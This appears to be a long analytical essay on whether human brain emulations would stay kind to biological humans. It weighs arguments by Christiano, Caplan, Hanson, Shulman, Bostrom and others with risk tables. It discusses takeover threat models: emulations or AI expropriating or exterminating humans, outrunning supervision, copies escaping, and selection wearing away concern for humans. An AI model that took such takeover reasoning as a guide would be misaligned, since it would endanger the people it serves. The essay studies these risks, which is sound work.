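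Oliver Habryka, who also argued with Christiano in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly*, doubted that a kind mind would keep favouring the beings who happen to exist. After enough reflection, it might see no reason to prefer them to better beings it could create with the same resources. Habryka thought he would more likely than not come to this view himself. He compared the change to how people stopped caring about the gods their ancestors worshipped. They stopped because the idea of a god no longer matched anything they cared about, not because they decided to be cruel to the gods.

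Christiano answered that this was a prediction about humans, and that he didn't believe humans would discard 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect. Emulations would have that time, because the decade-long test would give them 10,000 subjective years. If Habryka is right about people, he is also right about emulated people, and they could discard that much of their kindness during the test.

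The comparison with gods isn't perfect, because people stopped believing that the gods existed, while biological humans would still exist and could object. But emulations could stop thinking that a biological body matters and still care about people. They would be people themselves, and could easily decide that humanity had survived in them.

### Restraining everyone else

The argument so far has been about whether emulations would make a small sacrifice themselves. If many emulations or copy families share control, some may also have to stop others from doing harm, which could take far more concern. Someone might gladly give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of her income to keep Earth lit but be unwilling to fight a war over it.

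Suppose a thousand copy families run the economy, and each has only a 0.1% chance of ever being willing to ruin Earth for its own advantage. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one family is willing. Even if the average family were very kind, humans would still depend on the other families noticing a family that was willing to ruin Earth in time, and having the strength and the will to stop it.

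A race would make restraint harder. If industry doubles every month, a group that pauses for a month to move biological humans to safety ends up half the size of a rival that carries on. The same pause would cost the whole civilisation almost nothing if everyone took it together. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the likeliest reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because a few days' lead is worth little to a society as a whole but a lot to one side in a war. (Competition could also wear away the concern itself.)

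Biological humans might be a threat too. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, so killing everyone might be easier than guarding against that. Emulations would have a weaker reason to kill, because they could easily watch biological humans. A guard running 1,000 times faster than a human would have almost 17 subjective minutes to think about each second of human activity. Humans would then survive without privacy or political power.

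Redwood Research's rough odds for AI takeovers suggest how much inherited concern might help, though they exclude worlds where emulated minds hold much of the power. Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would want to keep humans alive, at least a little, at about 85%, and the chance that such slight concern wouldn't be enough to protect them from its industrial expansion at about 20%. The chance that the AI has some concern and that it suffices is therefore roughly 70% (85% × 80%). If emulations were certain to have the concern and nothing else changed, the figure would rise only to 80%. The remaining risk comes from impatience, uncoordinated races, and minds that never act on their smallest priorities. Redwood Research thinks that strong concern, enough to devote more than a thousandth of all resources to humans, would probably overcome these problems. An emulation of a decent person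 might well have that much concern.

If one emulation held all the power, it would have no rivals to restrain and could act on its concern. The danger is that everything would then depend on one person.

### Would a world of competing emulations be worth living in?

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) makes a hopeful case for both arrangements. Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care "at least a little bit" about its original. Wyeth expects that an emulation with sole control would guard its original carefully, improve her life, and try to stop later versions of itself from taking her apart for her atoms. Wyeth allows for exceptions, such as an emulation run 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it goes insane.

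This claim concerns one emulation and one original. If a thousand families of emulations each protected only their own original, they would save a thousand people. To cover the rest of humanity, Wyeth's argument must also rely on ordinary human decency, or at least on long chains of friends and relatives. Wyeth does expect an emulation to keep caring about its original's family and friends and about saving the world.

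Wyeth prefers a society of many emulations to a single ruler, and describes a world of competing emulations as one "I would actually want to live in". Wyeth says it sounds more interesting than letting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, build a benevolent machine god. But Wyeth hopes to be one of the early emulations and to help shape their culture and laws. A world can be worth living in for an emulation who helped shape it and still have no place for people who stay biological.

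One commenter replied that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow bigger differences than ever before. People could fill private servers with emulations and secretly do anything they liked to them. Governments might promise to protect the victims, but the commenter thought that democracies are stable partly because citizens could overthrow them. Emulations locked in a server couldn't, so governments would gradually come to serve those who had real influence. The commenter was worried about emulations, but the same argument applies to biological humans under emulation rule, who by assumption couldn't overthrow their rulers.

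Wyeth replied that nobody can predict an emulation society in that much detail, and that a huge amount of thought would go into planning once uploading looked practical. Another commenter objected that some people are simply dangerous, and described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anyone else. Wyeth proposed emulating many people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together and enforce rules on dangerous people, as they do now. This seems a reasonable way to protect emulations from each other, but it would protect biological humans only if the majority included them in the rules, and biological humans would have no way to insist on that.

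A third commenter thought that a fast copy would soon develop different values from its original. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the changes in their values, and that it was hard to imagine wanting to kill one's past self. He felt protective of the person he had been 10 or 15 years earlier. The commenter, however, could easily imagine being horrified by a future self after hundreds of years of drift in values. For a copy running 1,000 times as fast as a human, 15 subjective years pass in five and a half days, and 300 years in less than four months.

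## Caplan's argument that fast human-like minds would turn on humans

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and close friend of Hanson's, thinks emulations would be dangerous if they were like people, though he doesn't expect them to be. He criticised *The Age of Em* in a series of blog posts, and states his view most briefly in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He argues there that if emulations are psychologically like robots, biological humans will stay in charge of politics and business, and their creations won't rob or exterminate them. But if they are psychologically like people, they will probably do "terrible things" to the first biological humans they meet.

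Caplan uses "robot-like" to describe humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. He expects people to choose this type to copy, so he isn't worried. But an emulation that lives to serve its owner doesn't control anyone. Caplan predicts that emulations with both an ordinary human psychology and control over humans would turn on humans.

### Why human-like emulations would be dangerous

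Caplan expects emulations to develop a separate identity and a separate social network within a few of their own generations. If a generation lasts 30 subjective years and emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, three generations pass in 33 calendar days. By then, emulations might know about friendships with humans mainly from their elders' stories.

The emulations would also vastly outnumber biological humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Hanson compares these humans to retirees, assuming that social ties and shared institutions would protect people who are rich and idle. Caplan argues that humans would be rich from the start but would soon lose those social ties.

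Hanson's own book supports part of this. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan quotes its description of ordinary humans as mostly outsiders to the emulation economy. They could phone emulations or meet them in virtual reality, but only at human speed. They could watch recordings of selected fast events but not take part in them.

Emulations might forget humans more slowly than Caplan's generations suggest. Human generations lose touch with the past partly because every child starts with no memories of it, but Hanson expects emulations to include few children and many copies of adults. A copy started from a saved state made in the first week would remember her human mother as clearly as the original did, even if other emulations had since lived through subjective centuries. Employers would often prefer more recent saved states with up-to-date skills, so how quickly emulations became estranged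 from humans would depend partly on which states employers chose to copy.

### How a small risk adds up

In his first review of the book, Caplan (2016) assumed that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity (taking its property). Emulations live through millennia in one calendar year, so he estimated the chance per calendar year at around 40%.

If each generation has an independent chance p of an attack, the chance of getting through n generations safely is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.5%, the chance of an attack reaches 40% after about 102 generations. At 30 subjective years each, 102 generations take 3,060 subjective years, which fit into one calendar year only at a speed-up of about 3,000. Hanson's typical speed-up of 1,000 allows about 33 generations a year, which lowers the year's risk to 15%.

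A year is only a tenth of the decade-long test, however, and the risk keeps growing.

| Risk per generation | After 1 calendar year (33 generations) | After 2 years (67) | After 10 years (333) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 29% | 81% |
| 1% | 28% | 49% | 96% |

For humans to have a 90% chance of getting through the decade, the risk per generation would have to be about 0.03%. Nobody could estimate so small a risk from history, since even Caplan's 0.5% amounts to an average of one attack every 6,000 years, which is longer than recorded history.

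### Does the risk really keep growing?

The formula treats the risk in each generation as independent of the others. But a 0.5% risk could also reflect uncertainty about what emulations would be like. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would never attack humans, and a 50% chance that each generation would have a 1% risk of attacking. The average risk for the first generation is still 0.5%. But the total risk can never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that emulations would never attack, while Caplan's formula gives more than 99% after 1,000 generations.

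The difference is small in the first calendar year, when the total risk would be 14% instead of 15%, but after ten years the total would be 48% instead of 81%. If 333 generations passed without an attack, the chance that emulations were the harmless kind would rise from 50% to almost 97%, and the risk for the next generation would fall to about 0.03%.

Early peace would be less reassuring if Caplan is right that the risk of emulations turning on humans would rise as the two groups grew apart. If the risk started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each generation, the cumulative risk would be only about 5% after ten generations, or less than four calendar months, but 43% after a year. If the risk instead started at 0.5% and halved every generation, it would never add up to more than 1%. That might happen if respecting human property became an established habit, or if humans' share of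 the wealth shrank until it was no longer worth taking. Caplan's conclusion therefore depends on the emulations' attitude to humans never becoming stable.

The argument also depends on counting the risk in subjective time. That makes sense for dangers from within emulation society, such as a new ideology or a power struggle, because emulations could fit 1,000 years of politics into a calendar year. But some conflicts start with something humans do. A generation of 30 subjective years lasts 11 calendar days, and humans could do little in that time, so most generations of emulations would have no new grievance against them. An attack that required a lot of building or transport would also have to wait for machinery, which doesn't speed up with its operators.

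Suppose that humans' own actions cause four fifths of Caplan's 0.5% risk, and that those actions continue at the same rate per calendar year as before. Only the remaining 0.1% would then repeat with every emulation generation. The total risk for the first calendar year would be about 3% instead of 15%, but it would still reach 28% within a decade, so Caplan would still have reason for concern. Humans' slowness would also hurt them, because they could do very little in 11 days to win a new generation's friendship.

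### Hanson's answer

Hanson didn't dispute the calculation. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he replied that Caplan was reading more reassurance into the book than it offered, and that a "reasonable hope" of a peaceful retirement for humans did not mean "don't worry". Caplan wrote in a rejoinder that his own argument implied humans would probably be wiped out one year into the emulation era, and he asked Hanson whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

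In his rejoinder, Caplan claims more than his calculation supports. He calculated a 40% chance, which is less than even, and it was for expropriation, not extermination. But the difference could be small, because humans who lost everything they owned could starve.

Caplan and Hanson debated in public in October 2016. Caplan (2016) later reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant "at most" 30%, but wasn't sure what he had said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is a very high risk for Hanson to allow, given that his own scenario is hopeful.

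Hanson's values may explain why he finds it tolerable. In an exchange that Caplan (2016) published, Hanson rated possible futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. He gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the emulation era, and 4.9 to reaching it but having biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled, and wrote that no number of emulations could make up for the extinction of mankind. Hanson answered that the 0.1 difference was a huge harm, because the future as a whole is worth so much.

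This matters beyond the two economists' argument because an emulation could have the same values. It might sincerely regard the death of all biological humans as a terrible loss and still accept a substantial risk of it for the sake of a future full of emulations. Caplan was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, but an emulation that had lived for centuries among other emulations might no longer know anyone who would die.

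### Would emulations be docile slaves?

Caplan (2016) thinks that Hanson's whole forecast depends on which people get emulated. If owners copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, he thinks at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. In a later post, he wrote that he expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in effect, because most people wouldn't see them as human, so the law wouldn't treat them that way. Humans would also decide at first which brains to copy and what situation the copies would wake up in, and they would choose docile workers out of self-interest.

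Employers usually can't force the best possible work out of slaves, according to Caplan, because they don't know how much each slave can do. If they set the target too high, they end up punishing people who are already doing their best. With emulations, an owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten it with horrible pain if it fell short. Caplan compares docile emulations to farm animals and sees little reason to fear that they would organise a rebellion. (He also doubts that emulations would be conscious. If he is right, none of this would actually hurt anyone.)

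Caplan wrote that post in answer to Hanson, who had been reading about the economics of slavery. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson describes slavery as owning the rights to somebody's pain, actions and income, which owners have combined in different ways. For simple work such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton, owners tended to control slaves closely and threaten them with pain often. Slaves in complex jobs usually had more freedom in how they worked and could keep some of what they earned, because their owners needed them to be attentive or creative. Other owners let slaves live and work mostly as they chose if they made regular payments, much like people paying off a debt. Most emulations would do complex work, so Hanson expects close control to be inefficient for most of them.

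Caplan had argued in his earlier rejoinder that studies of motivation are about workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. Hanson had pointed out that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was generally unproductive, but Caplan said the camps were mainly meant to crush enemies, not to maximise output.

The historical evidence doesn't settle this, and some of Hanson's was wrong. He had written that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the US South, but Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the figure ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Slavery can therefore be the normal condition of a large part of society when it is legal and profitable. Hanson had also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors,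 but Hansen replied that historians have found those markets were well developed.

Prices give some idea of what slave owners wanted. A skilled blacksmith cost 55% more than a prime field hand, according to Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought*, while a disabled or unreliable slave could cost up to 65% less. Hanson found no data on docility itself, but reported that buyers valued a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, which suggests some demand for obedience. But a worker can be reliable and still have friends, opinions and a bad temper. Hanson said in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knew were "not remotely" robot-like, and asked Caplan to name any who were. He does expect emulations to be somewhat more submissive than people today, but not so submissive that they lose their personalities.

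The docility and the terror in Caplan's account are also in tension. People who happily work all day don't need to be threatened. If owners have to threaten emulations with horrible pain, then the emulations fear pain as humans do and have good reason to hate their owners. A fast, frightened and resentful human-like mind would be about the most dangerous kind of emulation for biological humans.

Owners would also have trouble supervising their slaves. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked once a day would leave a worker unsupervised for about three or four subjective years at a time. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. The fastest managers could do millennia of work between checks. Owners could put emulated overseers in charge, but then emulations would be running the firm and punishing the workers. McCluskey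 also couldn't see what would stop emulations from starting their own companies and getting rich before humans could react.

The first emulations might not accept slavery. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that early scanning would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Volunteers could insist on legal protection before they agreed. But emulations would be safe only while that protection lasted, and Hanson admits that if slavery were legal and one productive emulation became a slave, its copies could fill a whole sector of the economy.

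Hanson seems to have the better argument about skilled work. Managing a company or designing a new chip probably requires a fairly complete human mind. This is bad news for biological humans, because the most capable emulations would then be the kind Caplan fears. Even docile emulations would protect only their owners, who could order them to rob other people.

### One mind over many centuries

Caplan counts generations, but an emulation doesn't have to die. A single emulation could hold control for all 10,000 subjective years of the test without a new generation replacing it, though biological humans could still become strangers to it.

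An emulated father who ran at 1,000 times human speed and called his biological human daughter every Sunday would experience 19 years between calls. If he was 40 when he was scanned, his life as a biological human would make up 4% of his experience after one calendar year and 0.4% after ten. He might keep loving her all that time, but no father has ever lived under such conditions.

Long-term studies show that people change considerably even within an ordinary lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covers the longest gap. Scottish teachers had rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Sixty-three years later, 174 of the former pupils rated themselves on the same characteristics, and someone who knew them well rated them too. None of the six correlations between the old and new ratings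 was significantly different from zero, where zero means no relationship. A more complex model, which allowed for differences between raters, did find significant stability in how steady people's moods were.

These results may understate how stable people are, because different people made the ratings at each age and used only one question per characteristic. Studies over shorter periods, mostly of adults, have found more stability. Harris and colleagues cite a study of middle-aged men whose scores 30 years apart had correlations of 0.28 to 0.74. In another, Harvard alumni's scores about 45 years apart had correlations of 0.19 to 0.38.

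But correlations only compare people with each other. If every emulation lost its concern for humans at the same rate, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, yet humans would be in great danger. The change in the average would matter more to humans. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) estimated average changes between the ages of 15 and 90 from eight studies of 166,971 people. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people differ from each other) and openness by 0.54, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22.

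Values also change. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues analysed surveys that followed German peace activists for 18 years and members of the general population for 26. Participants' values kept changing until about age 40. As participants got older, they generally put more weight on helping others and on order and tradition, and less on success and power.

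These changes are mildly encouraging, since people seem to become a little kinder and less ambitious. People also go through them without becoming willing to kill, so a large change in personality can leave the most important restraints in place. But an emulation might value helping others as much as ever while coming to count mainly other emulations as "others". The participants in these studies also spent their whole lives among people of their own kind and speed, so the studies couldn't show whether anyone's restraint would survive without that.

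The studies are also far too short. An emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a human would live through the 63 years between the Scottish ratings in 23 days. Most long-term studies of adults' values have covered only three months to three years, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. Researchers can't follow anyone for centuries, because people don't live that long. And some of the events that change people, such as having children or falling ill, might never happen to an emulation.

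Two simple models show how little 60 years of data could reveal about people's values after 300 years. Suppose people's scores on some value correlate at 0.5 with their own scores 30 years earlier. If the correlation keeps halving every 30 years, it will be 0.25 after 60 years and 0.001 after 300. If instead a quarter of the variation between people is permanent and the rest fades, the correlation could be 0.33 after 60 years and still be 0.25 after 300. A study of 174 people could hardly tell 0.25 from 0.33, so it could hardly tell whether people's original values would still partly predict their values after 300 years or predict almost nothing.

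Emulations might stop changing before then. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after about a subjective century of work. That would be bad for the father's career, but it could help his daughter, because he might be too set in his ways to stop caring about her. He could also undo any drift by handing control, once a calendar month, to a copy of himself saved on his first day as an emulation, along with notes on the 83 years it had missed. The copy would love the daughter as much as he had at the start. But the older version would have to agree to hand over control, and by then he might no longer want to.

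### Could slower emulations keep the ties alive?

Some emulations could run at human speed. Hanson expects this of emulations that often talk to biological humans, because it is easier to talk to someone who thinks at a similar speed. The father could then call his daughter every Sunday, and only a week would pass for him between calls.

Slower emulations would also be cheap to run. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so one running 1,000 times faster than a human would cost about as much as 1,000 at human speed. If emulations used 1% of their computing power for human-speed emulations and the rest for these fast ones, the slow ones would outnumber the fast ones by about ten to one.

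Slow emulations would probably have much less influence than their numbers suggest. Hanson expects faster emulations to be richer, win arguments and become bosses. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, he compares slow emulations to ghosts, which others can talk to with some trouble but usually do better to ignore. Suppose a human-speed emulation served as an ambassador to a government that ran 1,000 times faster. If she visited once a day, almost three years would pass for the government between visits. She could move to faster hardware for the meeting, as Hanson suggests, to make conversation easy. But she would still have missed those three years, and the government might see her as more human than emulation.

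Intermediate speeds could help. An emulation running ten times faster than a human would experience ten weeks between weekly calls with a human friend, which is long but bearable. It could have friends who ran ten times faster than it did, and they could have friends who were ten times faster again. A human's concerns could then reach the fastest emulations through three friendships. But those emulations might care much less about a friend of a friend of a friend than about their own friends. Hanson also expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, which could leave wide gaps between them.

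Limiting the speed of all emulations would reduce the risk more. At human speed, a calendar decade is a third of a generation, so Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation would come to less than 0.2% over the whole test instead of 81%. Emulations could still outnumber humans and resent their wealth, but humans would have years to notice and respond. The limit would be hard to enforce, since Hanson expects people to be tempted to use faster emulations whenever they are in a race or an important negotiation. A group that secretly ran 1,000 times faster for one weekend would have five and a half subjective years to plan.

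## Shulman's and Bostrom's argument that copying would change who the emulations are

A population of emulations could stop caring about biological humans without any emulation changing its mind, if the ones who cared least made the most copies. Suppose laboratories scan a thousand people, and 999 refuse to copy themselves. The last one is glad to, and her numbers double every month. After ten months, she and her copies make up half the population, and after 17 months more than 99% of it. The other 999 still have their old values, but what happens to humans now depends mostly on her and her copies.

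This process is selection, and it means that scanning decent people isn't enough. It also matters which of them go on to make copies.

### Who makes the copies

Hanson argued in 1994 that falling wages would largely determine which emulations kept copying themselves. As wages fell, most would stop because they wouldn't wish such a life on anyone. Those who continued would be capable people who value life even when it is hard. He expected the dominant values to become those of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values".

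Something similar happens slowly among biological humans. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. A group like that could eventually outnumber everyone else, but it would take many generations, and the children might grow up to disagree with their parents. Emulations can multiply much faster, and each copy starts out with exactly its parent's values.

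Investors would speed this up. Before lending money for copies, they would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people would be most likely to repay. Investors might also try to change people's values with something like drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved state until they succeeded. Hanson didn't advocate this, but he thought someone would probably do it if it worked. He suspected people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

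None of this favours people who dislike humans. Someone willing to work hard for very little might be unusually kind, and Caplan expects the winners to be humble workaholics. But copying also multiplies the winners' other traits. If the most productive contract lawyer despises people who live off their investments, there will soon be a million lawyers who despise them. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs, so how well biological humans fare could depend heavily on who those few dozen were.

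Luck would matter less over time. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever values gave a copy family the best long-term return on its money. Emulations who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, and eventually so would those who made copies for companionship and couldn't afford them. The survivors would give up "frills", meaning anything that didn't raise productivity enough to cover its cost. Hanson expected raising children to be a poor investment. Looking after biological humans could easily be another, unless it kept the emulations' own property safe.

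Attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose a new copy would probably go broke and lose its hardware, but had a small chance of making a fortune. Many people would refuse to create it. Others would see its end as no worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, and Hanson expected their attitude to prevail.

### How a superorganism would work

Carl Shulman built on this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He argued that selection would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to serve the group's aims. He saw several ways in which these groups would outperform emulations who mainly want to stay alive.

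The simplest way is to use only a worker's best hours. Suppose a firm saves a contract lawyer's state at ten on a Tuesday morning, when she is at her sharpest after a good night's sleep. Whenever a short job comes in, the firm starts a fresh copy, which does the job while it is still sharp. The firm then deletes that copy and uses the hardware for the next copy. If a job requires background reading, one copy does the reading and the firm saves that copy's state afterwards.

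Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose the lawyer is one and a half times as productive at her best as on average. Hardware that never runs her while she is tired, asleep or at dinner would produce the equivalent of 36 of her ordinary working hours each day instead of eight. But each copy lives for less than an hour. A copy that wanted a future of its own would prefer to escape, while a member of a superorganism would finish the contract and accept deletion.

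Shulman considered better training even more important, because its benefits accumulate. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, keep the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some improvements would work only on copies of the person they were tested on, giving that person's copy family a growing lead.

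These experiments are risky for biological humans because the experimenters would be measuring performance. An alteration might make a negotiator 3% more effective by dulling her guilt, and the experimenters couldn't tell from her higher scores why she had improved. Shulman warned that competition could force everyone to adopt changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. After a hundred rounds, the copy family might have lost most of the negotiator's conscience while keeping her name and memories.

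A superorganism could also use saved states to keep its members loyal. All copies from one saved state begin with the same motives, so the superorganism could check those motives by putting some copies through psychological tests and staged situations and inspecting their software while they ran. Copies would normally grow apart as they had different experiences, but members could prevent this by agreeing to be deleted after a short time, before their values had changed much. The group could then have any number of members who wanted the same things and could trust each other without courts.

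### Why anyone would agree to deletion

Shulman thought that a superorganism could form without a new kind of mind, because some people already hold views that would lead them to accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than being the same individual. Shulman also cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

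That question is about a replacement made from you, but a copy facing deletion has to be content that its siblings will live on. Shulman answers that someone could think deletion was death and still accept it. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take over her commitments. Even a fairly selfish emulation has reason to create this loyalty. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other, and she can use the training methods to make them do so.

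Copies would need more than shared values to form a superorganism. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Shulman pointed out that a million copies who all believed that the individual comes first would make a poor one. They would need to value the group's needs above their own lives.

In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computing, and emulations who lived on their wages could no longer afford to run. A superorganism could also profit more easily from its own improvements. An ordinary company that trained a brilliant engineer would have to stop people from pirating her and stop her from flooding the market with copies of herself. Members of a superorganism would voluntarily limit how many copies they put on the market to keep the price up.

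A country could ban all this, but Shulman doubted the ban would last. If the leading economy doubled every few weeks, countries that kept the ban would soon be much poorer and weaker than those that didn't.

### War between replaceable members

Shulman's most alarming example is a contest between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever side strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned people would be horrified, because each would face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than ordinary deletion and replacement, since it would restart the lost members from saved states as it built new hardware with the spoils. If the surviving tenth doubled every month, the population would recover fully in about 100 days.

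Hanson had been calmer about war in 1994. He wrote that soldiers with recent backups wouldn't fear death, but he saw this as just another case of labour getting cheaper, and one that revealed little about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. That seems right about who would win, but Shulman's example is about which side would be willing to start a war.

Biological humans can't be restored from saved states. If the same war killed 90% of them, the survivors would need about 116 years to recover their numbers at 2% growth a year, close to the fastest that humanity has ever grown. Humans could be killed even if they weren't the target, because they might live near the hardware.

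At present, other people's fear of dying gives bystanders some protection, because leaders who won't risk their own cities also spare everyone downwind. A superorganism with good backups would lack this reason to hold back, and would avoid the war for the humans' sake only if its shared aims included keeping them alive. Some superorganisms might have that aim, and they would regard the war as a catastrophe however quickly they could replace their own members. Shulman's example therefore shows that humans would have to rely much more on what a superorganism's aims were, but it doesn't show that superorganisms would be callous.

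### Bostrom's two dangers

Shulman connects superorganisms to two dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described. In the first, an emulation with objectionable values takes over the world. In Bostrom's version, it makes itself more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to find further improvements, and eventually imposes its values on everyone. In the second, which Bostrom discussed in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), emulations compete without restraint, and things that humans value, such as happiness, humour and conscious experience, largely disappear because they don't help anyone win.

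Shulman argues that superorganisms make the takeover more likely because they could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force with copies who agree. But they could also reduce the danger from competition for the same reason. If one superorganism or an alliance of them controlled the world, it could end the competition. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single highest decision-maker that nobody can challenge.

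Bostrom returned to competition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on worlds where no single power takes over. Two online reading group posts, *Superintelligence 17* and *Superintelligence 18*, summarise the first and middle parts of the chapter. If new minds receive resources from a common pool, minds that reproduce more will spread until each has little. Parents could avoid this by paying for their own offspring. Selection would probably favour minds that like working, but it isn't obvious whether they would be happy. They might hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services, until they were hardly individuals.

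In the long run, the most efficient workers might not be conscious, and Earth could have an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't trust evolution to prevent this. Minds that enjoy music and jokes evolved under conditions where such minds did well, and those conditions would change. He suggests, for example, that much human art serves to display wealth, and that auditors could one day certify wealth more cheaply.

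Hanson took part in the group's discussion and thought this picture too bleak. He said poor emulations would be free of pain, hunger and sickness unless they wanted them, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another participant replied that emulations who enjoyed the surroundings would lose out to those who thought only about work. Hanson agreed that the surroundings mustn't be too distracting, but said they could still be luxurious.

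For biological humans, it matters most whether competition would eliminate pity along with art and music. If it removed feelings that didn't earn money, the emulations in control after a few calendar years might be descended from decent people but have little of their decency. They might come to value a power station more than a town, even without hating humans.

### How much would kindness slow a copy family down?

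Whether selection would remove concern for humans depends on how much that concern slows copying. Suppose two families of copies start at the same size and could each double every month. One does nothing for humans, while the other protects them and grows 5% more slowly as a result. After a year, the first family has doubled 12 times and the second 11.4 times, which leaves the second with about 40% of the total population. After ten years, the second is six doublings behind, so the first is 64 times as large and the second's share is down to 1.5%.

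If protecting humans slows the kind family's growth by only one part in a billion, its share is still 49.999998% after ten years. The family would take about 83 million years to fall one doubling behind.

In general, if the kind family gives up a fraction c of its growth rate, its share after its rival has doubled n times is 1/(1 + 2^(cn)). Selection is weak as long as cn stays well below one. A small loss of growth can therefore matter if it lasts for enough doublings, but a tiny one can't matter in any period that biological humans need to worry about.

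| Growth given up for humans | Share after 1 year (12 doublings) | Share after 10 years (120 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 48% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 49.8% | 48% |
| One part in a billion | 50% | 50% |

But nobody could double 120 times, because doubling every month from humanity's present energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in under four years. If kindness slowed growth by 5%, the kind family would then have about 17% of the total. Once neither family could grow, slower growth would no longer matter, unless they began to fight over what they had.

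Sparing Earth would slow a family's growth a lot while emulations had only Earth to live on, but hardly at all once they had the solar system. Suppose the kind family grows 5% more slowly for the first 13 months and at almost full speed afterwards. Its share falls to 39% and stays there. But if saving the fields and forests halves its growth rate for those 13 months, it ends up with only about 1%. Most of the selection against kindness would therefore happen in the first year or so, when humans would have the least time to react.

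Even 1% of the solar system would be far more than anyone needs to sustain life on Earth, so the kind family could easily protect humans if its rivals let it. Humans' prospects would therefore be better if each family controlled its own share than if the largest family decided everything.

Kindness could also be a handicap that growth rates don't capture. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed Christiano's idea that agents with good values can match any rival by copying its strategy. A family that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people could grow as ruthlessly as everyone else and create the happy people afterwards. If that always worked, selection would not favor other values over good ones.

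Carlsmith listed ways it could fail. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal when its rival will do both. It may put more resources into keeping its values from drifting. It may also have to protect "the frail biological humans", which he called a unique vulnerability. A family that loves people who don't exist yet can put off helping them until it has won, but living humans need air and food throughout the contest. A rival could threaten to kill them to force the kind family to surrender.

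Carlsmith also distinguished arms races from a second problem that people often confuse with them. In an arms race, both sides would usually prefer to spend less, so both gain from an agreement. But some agents, which Carlsmith calls locusts, might want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A kind family couldn't make a deal with them to slow down, because they don't want to save anything for later. Faithful emulations of ordinary people would rarely start out as locusts, but a few might come close after enough rounds of selection for growth.

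### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson replied to Shulman's paper in a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it a little easier to cooperate, but saw no reason to expect them to form a world-sized superorganism. In nature and in human organisations, members of small units tend to share values much more than members of large ones. Values are largely consistent within a single brain, less so within a team or firm, and less still within a nation. That pattern would be odd if shared values were easy to achieve and hugely useful.

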